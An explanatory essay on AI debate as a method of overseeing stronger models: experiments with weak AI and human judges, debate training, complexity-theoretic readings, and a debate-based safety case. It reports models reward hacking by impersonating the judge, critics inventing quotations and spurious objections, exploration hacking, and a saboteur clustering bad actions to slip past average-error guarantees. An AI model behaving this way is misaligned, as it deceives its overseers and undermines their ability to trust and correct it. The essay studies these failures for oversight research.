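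The judge's score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. The last column of the table shows the share of the judge's correct rulings in which it had checked the answer for itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate over consultancy | Judge checks for itself: consultancy, then debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 65% | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
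| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 13% | +14.0 | 88%, 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 29% | +15.7 | 100%, 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 59% | +1.4 (not significant) | 82%, 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 52% | −0.2 (not significant) | 67%, 53% |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge kept checking after reading the critique. In the two failures, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues call this a hypothesis because they tested only five pairings. The size of the gain also depends on how the judge's instructions are worded. A simpler prompt cut the first row's gain to 7.3 points.

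Rebuttals made no measurable difference. On the three successful pairings, the judge gave the same verdict with or without them in 94 to 99 per cent of cases, so a single critique was enough. The theorem's power comes from long exchanges, but the theory doesn't call for one on these tasks, because a critic can refute a wrong program by naming one input on which it fails, just as Bob refutes Alice's smaller circuit by naming an input y. The experiment shows that a short debate can be enough when a short refutation exists, but not what happens when the only refutation is long.

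The critic could also agree with the proposer. A commenter on the post *When does debate help a weak judge* objected that this isn't adversarial debate and looks more like a grader with extra scaffolding. The reply accepted that the game wasn't adversarial.

### People who start out wrong

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge factual claims about COVID-19, on which many already held firm views. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 points, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3. Language models that played people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5 per cent accuracy with debate, compared with 70.1 per cent for the human judges.

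Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) reported the largest recent trial with human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror life and supersonic passenger aircraft. They balanced their 507 participants so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic, for instance that supersonic airliners never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated, each arguing for one statement, in three turns of at most 100 words each. In most conditions, participants chose a statement before the debate and again afterwards.

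| Method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% (significant) |
| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then a group vote | 43.1% | 62.5% (significant) |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% (significant) |

The gain from debate is statistically significant by the test they used, but it is smaller than it looks. The percentages correspond to 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after it. If all 92 people had tossed a coin after the debate, they would have got at least 53 right about 9 per cent of the time. Some of the 16-point rise may come from people with a wrong belief becoming unsure of it. The voting figures are further above chance, but they come from regrouping answers that Carro and colleagues had already collected. Letting the groups discuss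 the question after the debate brought no further gain.

AI judges did worse in the same trial. Without a planted belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent and lowered that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. When several copies of one model discussed a verdict, copies in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. Rahman and colleagues found that model judges were more accurate than people, while Carro and colleagues found that debate improved people more than models. These results are compatible because the first compares final accuracy and the second compares gains. The second is more worrying for developers who hope to replace human judges with models.

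Neither trial tests the theorem's mechanism. The judges lacked knowledge, the speeches ran in parallel and did not narrow the dispute to a single point, and no question needed a long argument. The trials are still relevant to premise 4, because they show that an opponent can sometimes weaken a judge's mistaken belief that a single advocate leaves unchanged.

How easily a skilled speaker can persuade people is a separate question. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. AI systems persuaded people more reliably than tournament winners, professional canvassers and world-championship debaters, even when the human experts had chosen their issues, researched them in advance and stood to win £1,000. In the last experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as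 canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising real donations to Save the Children.

The advantage seems to come from supplying a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the human experts tied with an AI system limited to human writing speed and message length. These conversations had one persuader and no opponent, so they resemble consultancy. The outcome measured was persuasion, which can lead towards the truth or away from it. In a debate, both sides would have the same ability to supply information, so its effects might cancel out, but only if it works equally well for true and false claims. A judge who responds to the quantity of information also isn't checking the steps of the argument.

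### Training with an opponent

Most of these experiments run a debate once, between models trained for other purposes. Theorem 1 assumes optimal play, so experiments that train the debaters come closer to its conditions.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. In the baseline, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the model played Alice, who wrote a solution, and the judge gave eight verdicts on it. Alice's reward was the fraction of verdicts that accepted the solution. In debate, the same model also played Bob, who criticised the solution and received the remaining fraction as his reward.

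In the baseline, Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30 per cent of the way through training about 90 per cent of its solutions contained them. The judge's rulings shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The judge's verdicts became less reliable, and rewards rose while accuracy fell. This is reward hacking, in which a system earns high scores without doing the task well. With Bob in the game, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 for the baseline and 77.3 for a model trained on the correct answers. It also stayed near its peak, which matters because developers without the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

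These gains depended on a length limit that isn't part of the theorem. When Bob could write as much as he liked, he soon won almost every debate by exploiting the judge's preference for long answers, so the researchers capped his critiques at 150 words or fewer. They think debate training without such limits leads to judge hacking by default. This fits what Hackenburg and colleagues found about quantity of information.

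One of their results does resemble the theory. They weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its rulings to fewer than 50 words. A debate with a critique and a rebuttal then kept the judge more reliable than a critique alone, and a critique alone was better than no debate. The rebuttal had added nothing with the stronger judge. So extra turns helped when the judge could do less for itself, as they should if the debaters are doing the judge's work. The debaters' arguments were less encouraging. With the weakened judge, Bob invented quotations and claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and Alice resorted to capital letters and accusations in her rebuttal.

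The rules also kept the debate from narrowing the judge's task. The judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was right, and a flawed argument can still reach a right answer. So a judge who found a flaw might still have to solve the problem, which Kenton, Janzer and colleagues say removes some of debate's theoretical advantage.

Other training results are less favourable. Wells and colleagues, using a similar design on easier problems, reportedly found that the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to deceive the judge with spurious objections. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization*, Gould and colleagues imitated training by picking the best of many attempts. Adding a critic improved accuracy, but optimising the critic brought little further improvement.

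Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained models to play prover-estimator debate, the protocol designed to prevent obfuscated arguments. This debate narrows to one sub-claim, so it is closer in form to the theorems than the other experiments are. They report that the players settled into degenerate strategies and that debate failed to elicit truthful reasoning. But the players were copies of a model with only one billion parameters, and the questions came from QuALITY, where Guan and Hou assume that anyone with basic reading skills could answer from the story. They used stronger models to rule on the final sub-claims. The failure shows that a small model didn't learn the game in up to 100 rounds of training. It is little evidence about larger models, or about questions that need a long argument.

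Debate-like training has already worked at scale in one field, writing mathematical proofs. Li and colleagues point to a system that Zhihong Shao and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek built in 2025. One model criticises a proof, and another checks whether the criticism is sound. The second check addresses a weakness that Irving and colleagues described in 2018, that a reported flaw may be spurious. The system solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. But it reads proofs in full, its training relied on proofs that human experts had graded, and its critics don't face opponents of equal strength before a fixed weak judge. Its results support the idea that checking criticisms improves supervision, but they don't test whether a judge can assess an argument correctly from one branch when it couldn't assess the whole.

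### An experiment on the mechanism

A direct test would vary the length of the argument and hold everything else fixed. The questions could come from a warehouse ledger. Each would give the opening stock and a list of T written instructions, such as "send a third of the blue crates to Leeds, rounding down", and ask how many blue crates are left at the end. The judge can see every instruction and carry out any one in about half a minute, so only the number of instructions makes the question hard.

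Alice states a final count, which is false in half of the debates. She and Bob then repeatedly halve the disputed part of the computation, as in the prime-counting debate, until one instruction remains, and the judge carries it out. The times below assume that each round takes the judge a minute to follow.

| Instructions | Time to work through them all | Rounds of debate | Time to judge the debate | Chance of finding one false step in 15 minutes of random checks |
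|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 minutes | 4 | 4.5 minutes | 100% |
| 64 | 32 minutes | 6 | 6.5 minutes | 47% |
| 256 | 2 hours | 8 | 8.5 minutes | 12% |
| 1,024 | 8.5 hours | 10 | 10.5 minutes | 3% |
| 4,096 | 34 hours | 12 | 12.5 minutes | 0.7% |

Every judge would have 15 minutes, whatever the length. The same pool of people, or the same frozen model, would judge under four conditions:

1. The judge works alone.
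2. A consultant supplies a complete record with the stock after each instruction, and the judge checks what it can.
3. Two debaters argue freely, with the same word limits, and the judge weighs the whole exchange.
4. Two debaters halve the dispute until one instruction remains.

If the theorem's mechanism works, accuracy in the fourth condition should stay close to the judge's accuracy on single instructions at every length, while accuracy in the first two conditions should fall towards 50 per cent as length increases. The experiment should therefore compare how accuracy changes with length, because a gap between debate and consultancy at one length could come from any of the other effects, including the one in the image game, where the opponent only kept the agent from fooling the judge. Telling 90 per cent accuracy from 80 takes about 200 judgements for each combination of length and condition,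 so five lengths and four conditions would need 4,000 judgements, or at most 1,000 hours of judging.

The debaters would first train against these judges or a model of them, because untrained liars would make the test too easy. The experimenters could then measure two kinds of failure separately. They would record how often Bob picks a half without an error when Alice is lying. They would also compare the judges' error rates on instructions the debaters steer towards and on random instructions. A large difference would mean the debaters had found the judges' systematic mistakes.

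Earlier designs resemble the ledger experiment in some respects. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight* combines a gap in ability with a knowledge gap of adjustable size. The ledger experiment would keep the knowledge gap at zero and use the ledger's length to make judging difficult.

Arithmetic is the easiest case, and a computer could answer these questions without any debate. A second version could replace the instructions with decisions that need a person, such as whether a customer's complaint deserves a refund under a written policy, where each refund changes the budget left for the next. The experimenters would have a panel judge every possible case in advance and treat its verdicts as correct. If accuracy stayed level in the ledger version but fell in the refund version, the cause would be human judgement or the debaters' ability to predict it, since the form of the debate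 would be the same in both.

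## Evidence of reach, necessary condition or ranking: three readings of the theorem

Nobody has yet run an experiment like the ledger test, so the case for using debate on long questions still rests mostly on theorems. Researchers read those theorems in three ways. Some take them as evidence of reach, meaning that debate can correctly settle questions the judge could not settle alone. Some treat them as a check that a good oversight method ought to pass under ideal conditions, even though real conditions will differ. Others use them to rank methods by the size of the complexity class each can solve in theory.

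### Reach beyond the judge's computing time

The judge in Theorem 1 only gives a verdict at the end of each debate. In the prime-counting example, that verdict depends on one primality test, which is enough to make the true count Alice's best opening claim. Developers can therefore set up a reward that favours the true count without knowing it. If PSPACE is larger than P, the theorem shows that people can sometimes reliably reward an answer they can't work out. The contract with 1,024 clauses shows this without any assumption about complexity classes.

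Conclusions about a real judge need much more from the five premises than an existence proof, which needs little because its judge can be any algorithm and its debaters can be perfect. Hubinger says in *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* that a person could trust the model's answers if they knew the model was optimal, but still couldn't check them. One commenter said that the result reduces trusting the model to trusting that training has reached the optimum. This is progress only if optimality is easier to establish than the model's trustworthiness. The verdicts alone can't establish optimality, because Alice may have won a debate either because her count was right or because Bob once picked the wrong half.

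Rohin Shah, who also commented on the post, finds the proof for debate more compelling than Hubinger's proofs for other methods. In Hubinger's proofs, people simulate a computer step by step, which Shah doesn't expect to happen in practice. In the proof for debate, two players narrow a disagreement, which is similar to the reason for expecting real debates to reward honesty.

A judge can also lack knowledge, and Theorem 1 doesn't help with that. Suppose the question is whether a valve was open at noon, and the only witnesses are two AI systems, Alice and Bob, that ran the plant and kept no record. Alice says the valve was open and Bob says it was shut. However far they narrow the dispute, the judge has nothing to check the last claim against.

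A judge who simply hasn't read the evidence is better off. In the model of *Debate is efficient with your time*, the judge can look up any bit of the input but reads only a few. One of its proofs adapts a game by Mauricio Karchmer and Avi Wigderson. Suppose that a circuit of "and" and "or" gates, arranged in 20 alternating levels, combines 1,048,576 sensor readings into a yes or a no, and Alice claims that the result is no:

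1. If the last gate is an "and", Alice has to name one of its two inputs that is a no.
2. That input comes from an "or" gate. If Bob thinks that this gate gives a yes, he has to name one of its inputs that is a yes.
3. They continue in turn until they reach a single sensor reading. The judge looks it up, and Alice wins if it is a no.

The judge reads 20 bits of directions and one of a million readings. This works only if the judge can look up that reading and trust it, which the judge of the valve dispute can't do.

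Some work on debate aims at more than this. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes research at OpenAI in late 2019 on how non-expert evaluators could get correct and helpful answers from experts. Non-experts may have plenty of time but lack facts, methods and concepts. For example, a dermatologist may recognise a disease from a rash, while a lay judge who reads the textbook description still can't tell whether the rash fits it.

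Theorem 1 doesn't cover missing concepts because H is a fixed procedure that already contains whatever the final test requires. A debater could try to teach the judge a concept during the debate, but the opponent could teach a misleading version of it, and the theorem doesn't imply that a person would tell the two apart. Reasons to expect debate to help a judge who lacks a concept have to come from experiments, and those with real judges mostly concern missing knowledge rather than missing concepts.

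### A check under ideal conditions

Shah accepts that Hubinger's theorems won't apply directly to reality, but compares them to proofs that a reinforcement learning algorithm converges under ideal conditions. He has much more faith in an algorithm that began with such a proof and was then adapted based on experiments.

Q-learning is a standard example. The algorithm keeps a table that estimates how good each action is in each situation, and it corrects an estimate whenever the system tries that action in that situation. In 1992 Christopher Watkins and Peter Dayan proved that the estimates converge to the right values if the system tries every action in every situation infinitely often and makes its corrections smaller in a suitable way. Video games have too many possible screens for such a table, so when DeepMind researchers trained a system to play Atari games in 2013, they replaced the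 table with a neural network. Because Q-learning with a network can diverge, they made training more stable by storing past experience and replaying it in random order. Their system learned to play several games well, although it met none of the theorem's conditions.

This kind of check can find faults in oversight rules before anyone trains a model. Suppose developers reward Alice for proposing smaller circuits, and the judge tests each one against the original on a hundred random inputs. An optimal Alice proposes circuits that match the original on nearly every input, even if they differ on some. More training makes this worse, because Alice gets better at proposing circuits whose differences the tests miss. Adding Bob, who can name an input on which the circuits differ, fixes the rules.

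A method that passes the check has avoided one kind of failure. In reinforcement learning, engineers have run many algorithms with and without convergence proofs and can compare the results. Nobody has a comparable record for methods of supervising AI systems, so it is harder to say how much trust passing the check deserves. Whether a method passes also depends on which ideal conditions are assumed. A single prover can reach PSPACE if the judge is an explicit algorithm, but not if human judgement is a random black box, which is why Irving treats relativisation as a necessary condition.

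### Whether a method needs a large class

Theorem 1 does not support the further claim that a method must reach a class as large as PSPACE to be worth developing. It shows that debate gives right answers if certain conditions hold, and implies nothing about methods that reach smaller classes.

Theorists have moved towards smaller classes since 2018. Prover-estimator debate mainly concerns the class that Brown-Cohen and colleagues write as NTIME^O(T), a version of NP with a time limit and a black box. It contains the problems where the answer is yes exactly when there is a proof that can be checked in T steps, some of which may consult human judgement. This protocol and the one by Li and colleagues also need a stable argument. They cover much less than PSPACE in theory, but they give guarantees for debaters with limited computing power, which their designers regard as progress.

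Many oversight questions may not need more than NP. If a program has a back door, someone can show the code and an input that triggers it. Showing that a program has no back door is harder, but a proof may exist if the programmers wrote the code with a proof in mind. Other questions alternate between "there is" and "for every". For example, overseers might ask whether there is a set of access rules such that, for every plan an intruder might follow, the guards have a response that stops it. A debate on this question needs three statements, in which Alice gives the rules, Bob gives a plan and Alice gives the response. That goes beyond NP but is still far from PSPACE, where the number of alternations grows with the size of the question.

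AI systems do only a limited amount of computation, which is another reason to doubt that PSPACE is necessary. A commenter on Hubinger's post imagined that people had no good algorithm for estimating the efficiency of a wind turbine design, so they asked a general AI system, which invented a new method for solving the equations and ran it. The problem had a polynomial-time solution all along, but people hadn't yet programmed it. Overseers then need to know whether the new method is sound, and a guarantee about problems that neither they nor the AI system could solve doesn't help them.

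This argument is similar to the one from physical machines, and it is incomplete. If a neural network answers yes after a trillion multiplications, a record of those multiplications proves that the network's output was yes, but not that yes is the right answer. The overseers need reasons they can judge, and these may be much longer than the network's computation. So the limits on AI systems make PSPACE look unnecessary, but they don't show that a smaller class is enough.

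A method can also fail in an idealised model yet work well on real problems. In 1947 George Dantzig introduced the simplex method for linear programming, which finds, for example, the cheapest mix of feeds that meets an animal's dietary needs. Victor Klee and George Minty later constructed problems on which a standard version takes exponentially many steps. Leonid Khachiyan proved in 1979 that the ellipsoid method always finishes in polynomial time, but it was much slower on ordinary problems. Industry kept using simplex, although a requirement of polynomial worst-case time would have ruled it out.

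The same may be true of supervising a single AI system with occasional human checks. But as with SAT solvers, the comparison is weaker when the system has a reason to look for the hard cases.

A proof that a method cannot work is a better reason to reject it than the lack of a proof that it works. The lower bound by Li and colleagues is a proof of the first kind, because it limits how few queries to human judgement can be enough. A developer who promises to use far fewer must be relying on some further fact about that judgement, and can be asked what it is.

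### Ranking methods by class

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say debate theory aims to guarantee correct human judgements for as complex a class of problems as possible. Hubinger had earlier used complexity classes to compare debate with other ways of training AI systems.

A method "accesses" a class in his sense only if every optimal model gives the right answers under the person's strategy. He also assumes that the models can be arbitrarily powerful and that the person can consult them during training.

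| Method | How it works | Class in Hubinger's list |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation learning | The model copies a person's answers | P |
| Debate | Two models argue and a person judges | PSPACE |
| Imitative amplification | The model learns to imitate a person who can consult the model | PSPACE |
| Recursive reward modelling | A person uses the model's help to score its answers | PSPACE |
| Market making | One model predicts the person's answer, and another looks for arguments that would change the prediction | EXPTIME |
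| Debate with cross-examination | The judge can also question separate copies of a debater | NEXP |
| Amplification or market making with pointers | The person can refer to texts that are too long to read | R, every problem that some algorithm can decide |

These results are lower bounds, so a method could be stronger than its place in the table suggests. A commenter on the post soon sketched a proof that amplification without pointers also reaches EXPTIME, and Hubinger agreed. This moved amplification above basic debate, although the method itself had not changed.

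The new proof also shows what a high place in the table can require. Suppose a computer runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, and the person has to say what symbol is in one memory cell at step t. The person asks the model about a few cells at step t − 1 and applies the computer's rule. Step numbers have only about 100 binary digits, so every question is short. An optimal model answers them all correctly, including the one about the final result.

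Suppose the model is right up to some step, makes one mistake there, and answers every later question consistently with it. Training compares each of the model's answers with the answer a person would work out from what the model said about the previous step. This can expose the mistake only when the question is about the step where it first occurs. If training picks steps at random, the chance of picking that one is less than 1 in 10³⁰, so the model could score almost perfectly in training and still give the wrong final result. In a debate about a run of the same length that uses little memory, a Bob who knows the correct states can find the mistake in 100 rounds of halving. Debate therefore has a way to search for the error, although its complexity class is smaller.

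Irving has argued that the ranking is still useful. People are unreliable, and he expects methods with higher complexity classes, other things being equal, to give them more help in noticing problems with AI systems. Cross-examination supports his view. It raises debate from PSPACE to NEXP and lets a judge catch a debater who uses one word in two senses. Suppose a debater, Alice, argues that a drug is "safe" because it rarely kills patients, and elsewhere that a "safe" drug needs no monitoring. A judge who sees only one of these claims may find nothing wrong with it. With cross-examination, the judge can ask separate copies of Alice what "safe" means in each claim.

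Irving doubts that R is the right class for market making, because the proof ignores practical limits on how much data people can provide. He also notes that a model with a deterministic judge can't represent a losing debater who gambles on a risky lie. Debates with more than two players might discourage such gambles, but a ranking by class wouldn't show that benefit.

A fallible judge can reverse the order. An exact judge loses nothing from extra rounds, since it can ignore them, but they may confuse a person. Suppose a judge has a 3 per cent chance of misunderstanding each round, and any misunderstanding leads to a wrong verdict. A one-round debate gives the right verdict 97 per cent of the time on questions it can settle, and half the time on the rest. A debate that always lasts ten rounds can settle all the questions, but gives the right verdict only about 74 per cent of the time. If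 more than about half of the questions need just one round, the shorter debate is more accurate overall, although its complexity class is smaller.

Some debate protocols make this kind of trade. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* lets Bob block doubtful questions, and the protocol by Li and colleagues lets him reject fragile arguments. Both rules give up some true claims in return for protection against human error.

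### What cryptographers learned about proofs

Brown-Cohen and Irving hope that debate protocols can do for AI training what cryptographic protocols do for computer security. They want provable guarantees under clear assumptions, in a model that matches practice. Cryptographers have long argued about how well the models in their own proofs match practice.

In the usual asymptotic definition, an encryption scheme is secure if every attacker with polynomial running time has only a negligible chance of breaking it as the key gets longer. This leaves open whether a 2,048-bit key is long enough. In the 1990s Mihir Bellare, Phillip Rogaway and others began proving results with explicit numbers, an approach called concrete security.

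One of Bellare and Rogaway's examples was a digital signature scheme that uses RSA. The proof turns any program that forges signatures into a program that solves the underlying RSA problem, so forging must be hard if that problem is. But if the forger computes up to 2⁶⁰ hash values, the new program's chance of success may be about 2⁶⁰ times smaller than the forger's. If solving the RSA problem takes 2⁸⁰ steps, the proof then guarantees only that forging takes about 2²⁰ steps, or a million, which a laptop can do in less than a second. Bellare and Rogaway therefore designed another scheme, with a proof in which the two programs' chances of success are almost equal. The figure of 19.9 million human answers in doubly-efficient debate comes from the same kind of calculation.

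Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes, in a series of papers that began with *Another Look at "Provable Security"* in 2004, argued that security proofs in cryptography guarantee less than the term "provable security" suggests. The proofs assume that certain problems are hard, which nobody has proved. Many rely on such an inefficient way of turning an attack into a solution to the hard problem that they guarantee little for keys of practical size. The formal model may also omit some attacks, such as timing how long a device takes to respond.

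Proofs can be wrong too. Bellare and Rogaway published an encryption method called OAEP in 1994, and it was already in wide use when Victor Shoup pointed out a gap in its proof in 2001. Other cryptographers soon found a valid proof for OAEP with RSA, though with a weaker numerical guarantee. In 2005 Hugo Krawczyk presented a protocol for agreeing on a secret key. It left out a check on incoming keys because the proof seemed to make the check unnecessary. Menezes then showed that leaving out the check made some versions open to attack.

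Oded Goldreich and other theorists rejected much of this critique. A proof can rule out every attack within its model, including attacks that nobody has thought of, and testing can't do that. Both sides have a point, but developers who drop human spot checks because a theorem implies that debate is enough would be repeating Krawczyk's mistake. Theorems about debate can also contain errors, as an early version of the result on prover-estimator debate did.

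Cryptographers can also tell which key sizes are too small from decades of attempts to factor large numbers. To choose the settings of a debate protocol, researchers would need to know how often people err on questions that skilled debaters choose, and how much those errors affect the conclusion. Nobody has measured either well enough. The bound of log m + 3 bits in *Debate is efficient with your time* is already concrete, but it assumes perfect debaters and an exact judge.

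### A theorem's place in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what such an argument would need if it relied on debate. The paper describes an imagined AI company that uses a slightly superhuman system for its own AI research. One copy answers researchers' questions but can't run code. Another works in a datacentre with no outside connection, for perhaps 12 hours at a time, on tasks that would take a person one or two weeks. It then sends back a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre. The main danger the paper considers is sabotage, such as faked results.

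The developers have to defend four claims:

| Claim | What a proof can contribute | What else the developers need |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the system to play the debate game well | That good players exist with realistic computing power | Signs that training has converged, and evidence that the system isn't holding back |
| A system that plays well is mostly right | That debate gives nearly the same answers as the full tree of arguments | Evidence that the full tree gives true answers, including tests of human judges and of the model that simulates them |
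| The error rate stays low during use | Little | Continued debate and retraining, with evidence that both are set up correctly |
| The system can't cause unacceptable harm at that error rate | A calculation, once the error rate is known | An analysis of how sabotage could happen, and secure isolation of the datacentre |

Theorem 1 can't supply either proof in the first two rows, because its debaters have unlimited computing power. Buhl and colleagues mention the classical results and then look for a more realistic standard, in which Bob needs at most polynomially more computing power than Alice. They rely on prover-estimator debate, which was still unpublished when they wrote.

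Even with both proofs, large parts of the argument would be missing. The developers would have to rule out exploration hacking, in which a system avoids trying a successful strategy during training so that training won't reinforce it. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it doesn't want people to know about. Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to detect this, but they don't know how to get a robust guarantee against it. They also give no evidence for the claim that small errors won't change the results of the full tree, and they expect getting good human input to be among the hardest parts.

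Buhl and colleagues call their argument an "asymptotic guarantee", but "asymptotic" here refers to training approaching its best possible result, not to questions growing longer, as in complexity theory. Let h be the most harm that one decision can do, k the delay before retraining, ε the error rate and T the number of decisions. They suggest that the total loss, compared with a perfectly aligned system, could be of order hk√T + hεT. If k is 10 and ε is 1 per cent, the two terms are equal after a million decisions. Beyond that, the second term, which comes from errors that training never removed, accounts for most of the loss.

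The fourth claim also needs more than an average error rate. Suppose a run in the datacentre involves 1,000 actions, 1 per cent of actions are bad on average, and sabotage takes 50 bad actions. If errors are independent, fewer than one run in 10¹⁸ will contain that many. But the average would also be 1 per cent if one run in five contained 50 bad actions and the others contained none. A system trying to sabotage research would have reason to group its bad actions in this way. The developers therefore need a limit on errors within a single run. Guarantees that hold for each question separately, like the one by Li and colleagues, are closer to this than guarantees about an average.

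Buhl and colleagues conclude that their argument "is not strong with current techniques". It also covers only settings where a few mistakes do little harm. When a single action can be disastrous, retraining comes too late, and the last two claims fail. They hope to extend the argument by adding debate about candidate actions before the system carries them out.

Safety engineers object more broadly to arguments of this type. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, say that most safety cases for advanced AI focus on whether a finished system is safe to release, whereas in aviation and nuclear power a safety case begins early in development and continues until the system is retired. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, and crash-free tests are only part of the evidence.

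The debate sketch partly answers this objection because its argument relies on how developers train the system and continue to train it during use. But it starts with a model that has already had its initial training on text. Engineers following Feakins and colleagues would also ask what that training data contained, which hazards the developers identified before they started, and whether they should have built the system at all. Theorems about debate have no bearing on those decisions.
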